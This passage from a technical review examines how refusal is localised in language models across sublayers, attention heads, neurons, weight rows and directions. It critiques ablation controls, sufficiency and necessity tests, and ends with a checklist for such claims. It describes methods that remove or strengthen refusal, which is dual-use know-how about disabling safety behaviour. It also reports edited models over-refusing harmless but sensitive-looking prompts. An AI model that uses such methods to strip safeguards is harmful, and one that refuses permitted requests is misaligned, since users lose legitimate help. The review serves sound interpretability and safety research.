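The components in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* are much larger. Each is a sublayer, either the whole attention part or the whole feed-forward part of one layer. The paper takes a refusal direction from one layer in each of four models, with 2 to 24 billion parameters, and considers only the components before that layer. Its intervention subtracts only the refusal direction from a sublayer's output.

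The search uses no gradients. It starts with all these components and discards those that contribute least, measuring contribution first by the projection onto the refusal direction and then by the model's behaviour. The remaining sets contain 10 to 13 components out of 27 to 39, or 28% to 48%. Intervening on these sets has 88% to 101% of the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream directly.

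In the paper's check, intervening only on the discarded components produced 2% of the full effect in Gemma-2-2B and 3% in Phi-4-mini, but 18% in Mistral-Small and 35% in Qwen3-4B. So the discarded components also carried a useful part of the signal in the last two models.

Early in the search, leaving any single sublayer out of the intervention made almost no difference, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But a sublayer left out of the intervention can write its refusal signal again, so no single sublayer's signal was enough to bring refusal back, whereas in the earlier example of two redundant heads, either head would have been enough. The result fits better with many small contributions that add up and trigger refusal once their total is large enough. The measure may add to the effect, since the share of prompts answered hardly changes until the model is close to switching between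 answering and refusing.

The exact list of components depends on the stopping rule. Across the rules tested in the paper, the lists contained 20% to 56% of the available components. The paper describes performance as stable to within about five percentage points, but success fell by 13 to 20 points in three of the four models under the rule that kept the fewest candidates. Random tie-breaking also changed the lists, although 8 to 12 components in each model appeared every time.

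Attention sublayers made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. Their outputs tended to point along it on harmful prompts and perpendicular or opposite to it on harmless ones. Feed-forward sublayers wrote towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. A first-order score that uses zero as its reference could therefore rank feed-forward sublayers first, while one that uses a matched harmless prompt would favour attention sublayers.

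Wei and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. They found refusal easier to separate from general ability in feed-forward layers, where the top weights for refusals and for general text overlapped less than in attention layers. Lower overlap means that the weights are more specific to refusal, not that they contribute more to it. Attention could supply most of the signal that distinguishes harmful requests through weights that the model also uses for ordinary text.

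### Heads shared with another kind of refusal

Models also decline questions they cannot answer, such as a request for the phone number of a fictional character. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts, with one for each kind of refusal and an answerable counterpart to each. They studied the original chat models of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, as well as versions they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

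To find the attention heads that both refusals share, they scored each head by its direct contribution to a common direction d:

score = mean of (output on refused prompt − output on answerable prompt) · d

This score is linear and uses no gradient, so it leaves out any effect through later layers. In all three further-trained models, ablating the five highest-scoring heads lowered the projection onto d more than ablating random heads did. Patching the outputs of the highest-scoring heads into runs on answerable prompts raised the projection. These heads were in the last fifth of the layers in the Llama and Qwen models, but were spread over earlier layers in Gemma.

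The score and ablation agree partly because both use the same projection. Removing the heads that write most strongly along a direction should lower the projection onto it, whether or not the model still refuses. Son and colleagues did not measure refusals in this test, and they do not claim to have found a complete circuit. The late heads in Llama and Qwen may also affect little more than the wording. At the last layer of the Llama model, the common direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret", and Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers for this reason.

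Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones keeps the shared heads on the list, because these heads respond both to safety refusals and to refusals of unanswerable questions. Comparing harmful prompts with unanswerable questions that the model refuses would remove the shared heads and leave components specific to safety. The better comparison depends on what the list is for.

### Directions and features

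Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each model's activations. The direction does not identify which components produce refusal, since every head and feed-forward block can write along it.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. In Son and colleagues' six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. The two kinds of refusal therefore overlap only partly. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that describes refusal as a subspace with several dimensions, although its own search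 uses only one.

Sparse autoencoders divide the activations more finely. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used them on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT to look for sets of latents whose ablation turns a refusal into compliance on a given harmful prompt. They started with latents close to a refusal direction, reduced these to a minimal set, and then looked for interactions between that set and the other active latents.

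For the last step they used a factorisation machine, a model that in its standard form predicts an outcome from single and paired effects:

prediction = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ_{i<j} (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ describes the state of latent i, and vᵢ is a short vector learned for it. The dot product of two such vectors gives the strength of that pair's interaction. For 1,000 latents there are 499,500 pairs, but vectors of length 10 contain only 10,000 numbers in total. The method can therefore estimate interactions for pairs with few or no tests, but it assumes that the interactions follow a simple pattern. Confirming any one interaction still requires ablating the pair.

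Prakash and colleagues report redundant latents that stay dormant until others are suppressed. This resembles the example of two redundant heads more closely than the flat results for sublayers do. If "dormant" means zero activation, a dormant latent's activation × gradient score is zero and zero-ablating it has no effect, so a search that tests latents one at a time would miss it by either method.

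### Why the reported sizes differ

These studies, together with the neuron search by Liu and colleagues, give very different impressions of how much of a network refusal needs.

| Study | Component | Reported size | Intervention | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weight | Under 3% of weights | Set to zero | Responses without refusal phrases |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | Row of a weight matrix | 1–2% of weights | Restore value from before fine-tuning | Judge's rating of responses |
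| Liu and colleagues | Neuron | 50 of 350,208 | Set to zero | Refusal margin |
| Son and colleagues | Attention head | 5 per model | Ablate or patch | Projection onto a direction |
| *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* | Sublayer | 28–48% of those before one layer | Remove refusal direction from output | Responses judged harmful |
| Arditi and colleagues | Direction | 1 | Remove from residual stream | Refusal phrases |

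Part of the difference comes from whether the components are neurons, blocks or directions. In a model with 30 feed-forward blocks of 10,000 neurons each, refusal might depend on ten neurons, one in each of ten blocks. It would then depend on 0.003% of the neurons but a third of the blocks. If all ten neurons write along the same vector, it would also depend on just one direction. All three descriptions are correct, and refusal is equally localised in each.

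The percentage a set represents also depends on whether it is measured against the components before the chosen layer or the whole model. The set for Qwen3-4B contains 11 components, which is 28% of the 39 before the chosen layer and 15% of the model's 72 sublayers.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that 51% to 54% of the residual stream's dimensions account for 95% of the refusal direction's squared length in its four models, and treats this as a second kind of sparsity. A vector with random, normally distributed entries would need about 55% of its dimensions to reach 95%, so the refusal direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one by this measure.

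Wei and colleagues needed a 3% region containing 200 million weights, about 500 times the roughly 400,000 weights in the 50 Qwen3-4B neurons, so differences between components cannot explain the gap. The studies used different models and different standards of success. Wei and colleagues required the model to stop refusing almost completely, and the 50 neurons would not have met that standard because ablating them rarely produced harmful compliance. The 3% figure also depends on the test, since fewer weights were enough when the prompts included an attack.

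Two of the studies searched the same model, Qwen3-4B, but the components they found do not overlap. The 50 neurons are in the last seven of its 36 layers, while the selected sublayers are all in roughly the first half. The methods made this likely, because the sublayer search excludes everything after the layer that supplies the refusal direction, and the neuron score counts only direct effects on the output, which favours late neurons. Both results could be right if the earlier sublayers build up the signal to refuse and the late neurons turn it into a standard refusal. This would fit with the model giving warnings instead of refusals when the late neurons were removed. Testing it would require intervening on both groups in the same experiment.

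### Where scores and ablations have been compared

In the sublayer study, two feed-forward sublayers of Qwen3-4B wrote against the refusal direction. Judging by a signed projection, removing their contribution should strengthen refusal. Yet leaving either of them out of the intervention lowered its success rate by about ten percentage points. The sublayers may affect refusal indirectly, through later layers. A gradient would include this indirect effect, but a direct projection ignores it.

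*Matryoshka attribution* makes a broader comparison, but on tasks such as naming the recipient, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Activation patching ranked components similarly to Expected Gradients and the learned masks. Methods that performed poorly, including a plain activation × gradient score, agreed with these rankings on attention heads but not on feed-forward blocks. If the same holds for refusal, a single gradient should identify the relevant heads reasonably well, but feed-forward blocks would need averaged gradients or ablation.

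There is less evidence for refusal itself. Wei and colleagues ablated their selected weights as a group, and with millions of weights they could not have tested each one. The gradient baseline in *Matryoshka attribution* was also judged by the effect of its whole selection. Success in these tests shows that a set contains enough of what refusal needs, but not that the individual scores are accurate or that another method would choose the same components. Li and colleagues found little overlap between selections from different prompt sets, which is a reason to doubt that another method would.

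None of these group results separates the error of the linear estimate from interactions between components. This would be easiest to do with sublayers. With at most 39 components per model, ablating each one on a hundred prompts takes no more than 3,900 forward passes, and computing gradient scores for the same prompts takes a few hundred passes. Comparing each component's gradient score with its ablation effect would measure the error of the linear estimate, and comparing the sum of the separate ablation effects with the effect of ablating the components together would measure the interactions. Both could be measured for refusal in models that researchers have already studied.

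## Testing whether the selected components carry the behaviour

A ranking by first-order scores is a hypothesis about which components a behaviour depends on. If ablating the top components changes the behaviour, that supports the hypothesis only weakly, because removing almost any large set of components changes what a model does. A convincing case needs several tests, and Eswar and colleagues ran many of them for refusal. Their audit is the main example here, partly because it falls short in places.

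One study compared seven ways of selecting rows of weight matrices: random choice, weight magnitude, Wanda, mean activation, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, and an average of the ranks from the previous two. Neither integrated gradients nor relevance propagation is the plain product of a gradient and a weight or activation, so the results may not carry over to the simplest first-order scores.

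### Ordinary text first

Before turning to refusal, Eswar and colleagues tested whether each selector could find rows that a model can do without. In five base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, they zeroed the 30% of rows that each selector ranked lowest and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. They also measured stability, the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and from 128. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact, the results were:

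| Selector | Stability | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Average of ranks | 0.945 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Random | – | 762,286 |

Mean activation and Wanda each ranked the rows almost identically on both samples, but zeroing the rows that either score ranked lowest made the model worse than one that gives every token the same probability. Such a model would have a perplexity of about 128,000, the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, and both pruned models had a higher perplexity. A score can be stable simply because it hardly depends on the text. Weight magnitude doesn't use the text at all, so its ranking is the same on every sample, yet zeroing the rows it ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 1.05 million.

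Even with the best selector, the average of ranks, mean accuracy on eight ordinary tasks fell from 0.671 to 0.392 at this level.

Eswar and colleagues also zeroed the highest-ranked 30% of rows and subtracted the perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% to get a "validity gap". This gap is not very informative at 30%, because zeroing the top rows left both models worse than uniform guessing, with a perplexity of 8.3 million for relevance propagation and 1.5 million for the average of ranks. The gap therefore favours relevance propagation, although zeroing its lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity much more than zeroing those ranked lowest by the average of ranks.

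### Held-out prompts

Eswar and colleagues tested refusal in four instruction-tuned models on five kinds of harmful request: hate, crime, adult, medical and legal. They scored the rows on 64 matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts, zeroed the rows scored as contributing most to compliance, and counted refusals on 500 harmful and 500 benign held-out prompts. A selection that had only fitted the 64 pairs would have had little effect on the new prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows selected by relevance propagation raised the refusal rate on hate prompts from 0.49 to 0.81.

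However, the reported setting was the best of 36 combinations of penalty strength and number of rows, chosen because it produced the most refusals on these same test prompts. Sampling noise would typically add no more than about 0.04 to the best of 36 equally good settings. There were also real differences between the settings, since five others listed for hate prompts gave results between 0.61 and 0.80. The effect is clearly real, but its reported size is a best case. Using a third set of prompts only to choose the settings would have avoided this problem.

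They also tested the edited models on SorryBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, and argue that success there makes it unlikely that the models had only learned to begin their responses like refusals. The results with random rows weaken this argument. On crime prompts, the refusal rate was 0.86 with relevance propagation, 0.76 with integrated gradients and 0.84 with random rows. On hate prompts, it was 0.94 with relevance propagation, 0.80 with integrated gradients and 0.78 with random rows.

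New prompts should also differ in wording from the scoring prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Averaging scores over templates would have mixed two circuits into one list. None of the tasks in the study involved refusal, but if refusal behaves the same way, components found with blunt requests may not be the ones that matter when the same request comes as a role-play.

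### Random rows from the same layers

A selector might succeed only because it chooses the right layers. To check this, the experimenter counts how many rows the selector took from each layer and zeroes the same number there at random. If the random rows work as well, the scores have located some layers but not the components within them. Eswar and colleagues ran this control for relevance propagation on Llama-3.1-8B, with three random sets for each kind of request:

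| Request | Rows zeroed | Refusal rate, selected rows | Refusal rate, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 |

The selected rows did far better than the random control rows in every case. On the hate prompts, however, part of that gap arose because zeroing random rows lowered the refusal rate below the unedited model's 0.488. The selected rows beat the control by 0.54 but the unedited model by only 0.33.

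The medical and legal controls are harder to interpret. Zeroing a random 10% of rows in the base Llama-3.2-1B raised its perplexity from 16.5 to about 11,400. If the control models here were in a similar state, they failed to refuse because they could no longer write sentences. The selected rows had an advantage because the selection penalised rows that matter for general text. A fairer control would match the random rows to the selected ones on importance for general text as well as on layer. The comparisons at 1% and 2% suffer less from this problem, so they are more convincing.

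Three random sets are also very few. If the selected rows were no better than random ones, they would still beat all three a quarter of the time. It takes 19 random sets to bring that chance down to 5%. But the selected rows did better than the random sets by wide margins on all five kinds of request, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

On ordinary text, relevance propagation surprisingly did worse than the same control at choosing rows within a layer. Zeroing the 30% of rows it chose in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity to 830, while zeroing random rows from the same layers raised it to 459. On Qwen3-8B the figures were 724 and 649. Relevance propagation therefore did well in this test only because of the layers it chose. Eswar and colleagues do not mention this because they compare the control only with the average of ranks, which had a perplexity of 66. Integrated gradients did much better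 than the control, with perplexities of 98 against 1,301 on Llama and 229 against 3,239 on Qwen.

### Sufficiency

Eswar and colleagues call a set of rows sufficient if zeroing it produces the intended effect. By that definition, their rows are sufficient to install refusal, but they are not the source of refusal. Suppose some components push the refusal margin up by 2 and others push it down by 3, so the margin is −1 and the model complies. Zeroing opposing components that contribute −2 raises the margin to +1, and the model refuses. The components that supply the original +2 are not among the selected rows. One could look for them by reversing the sign of the score, but Eswar and colleagues withheld any lists made this way because such lists could be used to strip refusal from a model.

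Research on circuits uses a different test of sufficiency, in which the experimenter keeps the selected components and ablates everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, measure the result as

f = (M(circuit only) − M(everything ablated)) / (M(full model) − M(everything ablated))

If the metric is 3 for the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, f is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components opposing the behaviour can have an f above 1. The benchmark therefore summarises f over circuits of many sizes in two ways. One is the area under the curve of f, which values above 1 increase. The other is the area between the curve and 1, where any departure from the full model counts as an error.

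*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on hidden test data from a competition based on the benchmark. The table gives the second summary, for which lower is better. The last row is an entry by Nikankin and colleagues that, among other changes, discards edges whose scores change sign when the data are resampled.

| Method | Name identification, GPT-2 | Name identification, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
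|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Entry that drops unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

First-order scores, which use a single gradient, did about as well as the averaged gradients of EAP-IG in most of these cases, and slightly better on the two question-answering tasks. However, the scores have to use the same kind of reference value as the ablation test. The benchmark ablates components by inserting activations from another prompt, and attribution patching scored 0.29 on GPT-2 instead of 0.03 when it used the mean as its reference.

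A circuit can reproduce the behaviour and still contain the wrong edges. Mueller and colleagues trained one model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the edges directly. The chance that a true edge ranked above another edge was 0.73 for attribution patching and 0.71 for EAP-IG, where guessing would give 0.5.

The benchmark has no refusal task, and all of its tasks have short answers with a clear correct token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also points out that the benchmark works with whole heads and feed-forward blocks, which are much larger than neurons.

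### Necessity

Components are necessary if the behaviour cannot occur without them. Testing this for refusal means starting with a model that refuses, removing the components, and checking whether it now complies with coherent answers. If it still refuses, the components were not necessary, perhaps because backup components took over. Eswar and colleagues say they do not test necessity, and their intervention could not test it, because it removes what opposes refusal.

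Eswar and colleagues have evidence that no single set of rows has to be removed to install refusal. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both worked, but the Jaccard index of their top 1% of rows was only 0.03 to 0.06 in all four models. The index divides the number of rows on both lists by the number on at least one. For two lists of equal length, these values mean that 6% to 11% of each list is also on the other, not 3 to 6 rows in every 100 as Eswar and colleagues describe it. The overlap expected by chance is 1%. The top rows were also at different depths. For hate prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of those selected by relevance propagation were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those selected by integrated gradients were in the first third.

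Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a redundant subspace. That is plausible, but on Llama-3.1-8B the two lists still share over a thousand rows, which might account for much of the effect. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the others, would show whether they do. Any redundancy would also be among the components that favour compliance, and the components that produce refusal could be organised differently.

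### Damage to other abilities

After the edit for hate prompts, with components selected by relevance propagation, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.4% of the benign prompts matched to the harmful ones. But it refused 78% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, up from about 30% before the edit. Across the gradient-based selectors and the five kinds of request, this rate rose to between 57% and 88%. The edit seems to have made the model more likely to refuse anything that sounds sensitive, and the matched benign prompts were too easy to reveal this.

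The unedited model solved 51% of a set of arithmetic word problems. The edits for hate and crime lowered this by 22 to 34 percentage points, or between two-fifths and two-thirds of the original score. Perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points in the same models, so checking general ability by perplexity alone would have missed most of the damage.

The medical and legal edits with relevance propagation were worse. Arithmetic accuracy fell to zero, and accuracy on a broad four-option multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 68% to 23%, slightly below chance. A refusal rate of 0.77 on medical prompts means little when the model has lost so much general ability.

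### Other models and other samples

The main result held up on other models. Zeroing the rows chosen by either gradient-based method increased refusal in all four. The ranking of the methods varied, however. Integrated gradients won nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, while the two methods won five each on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The best method for one model may therefore be the wrong choice for another. The layer-matched control for refusal covers only one method on one model, so the evidence that the exact rows matter is much narrower than the evidence that the edit increases refusal.

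Scores also vary from one set of prompts to another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ablated every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the linear estimate added noise to a quantity that already varied.

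Averaging reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is small enough to tell a strong component from a weak one, but too large to rank the many components near the cut-off, which decide much of a list's membership. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times with replacement and rebuilt the circuit each time with EAP-IG. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

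Changing the method had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, variants of the same family of scores produced circuits whose Jaccard index with a typical circuit was sometimes below 0.1. But these circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, and on name identification they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from circuits that had not captured the task.

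Wu and colleagues reduce the variation by changing how EAP-IG combines its gradients. Instead of multiplying the average gradient by the total change in activation, their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that takes place at that step:

score = Σ gradient at step k × (activation at step k+1 − activation at step k)

Suppose an activation rises by 1.8 in the first of two steps and by 0.2 in the second, and the gradients are 0.1 and 1.0. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, although the gradient was high only while the activation barely moved. CEAP multiplies the gradient by the change at each step and adds the results, which gives 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. The second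 result matters as much as the first because, as mean activation shows, stability is worth little by itself.

### Editing and retraining

People often try to locate a behaviour in order to change it, but the best place to change it may be somewhere else. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located facts in language models with a form of activation patching, then tried to overwrite those facts at various layers. The localisation results were not a useful guide to which layer to edit. By contrast, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports that edits restricted to the components that look up a fact were more robust when the question took a different form. Both results can be true, because an edit in the wrong place may override a fact for one phrasing and leave the original mechanism intact for others. Similarly, an edit that makes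 a model refuse is weak evidence about where the model's own refusals come from.

Engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it, so the loss immediately after pruning may not predict the network's final performance. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) tested this in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* by training about 37,000 models. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of pruned networks that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They counted the relationship as valid if τ was above 0.2 in the expected direction, which requires only about 60% of pairs to agree. The loss after pruning roughly predicted performance after retraining for a small classifier of handwritten digits, but the correlation was negligible for ResNet56 on small colour images and in larger experiments.

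The larger networks had too many filters to try every combination, so Feng and colleagues sampled combinations at random, mostly removing half of the filters in each layer. Nearly all of these samples are probably bad choices, and the loss may be more predictive when comparing a careful selection with a careless one. The experiments covered image classifiers and one model that takes images and text, but no text-only language model.

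For refusal too, the immediate damage from removing components may be a poor guide to the model's final behaviour. The choice of retraining data affected how much refusal came back in pruned models, and fine-tuning broke refusal even when Wei and colleagues froze the weights that refusal most depended on. Because a first-order score estimates the immediate effect of removal, only testing the retrained model can establish the effect after retraining.

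### A checklist for localisation claims

- Name the metric, the type of component and the reference value, and state whether the components support the behaviour or oppose it.
- Use separate prompts for computing scores, choosing settings and testing, and include wordings in the test that the scores never saw.
- Compare the result with the unedited model and with at least 19 random sets, matched by layer and, if possible, by importance for general text.
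- Claim sufficiency, necessity or specificity only where an experiment tested it.
- Measure reasoning and the refusal of harmless but sensitive requests, not just perplexity.
- Report how much the list changes when the prompts are resampled, next to evidence that the selection works.
- Repeat the experiment on another model, with its controls.
- If the model will be retrained, test it again afterwards.
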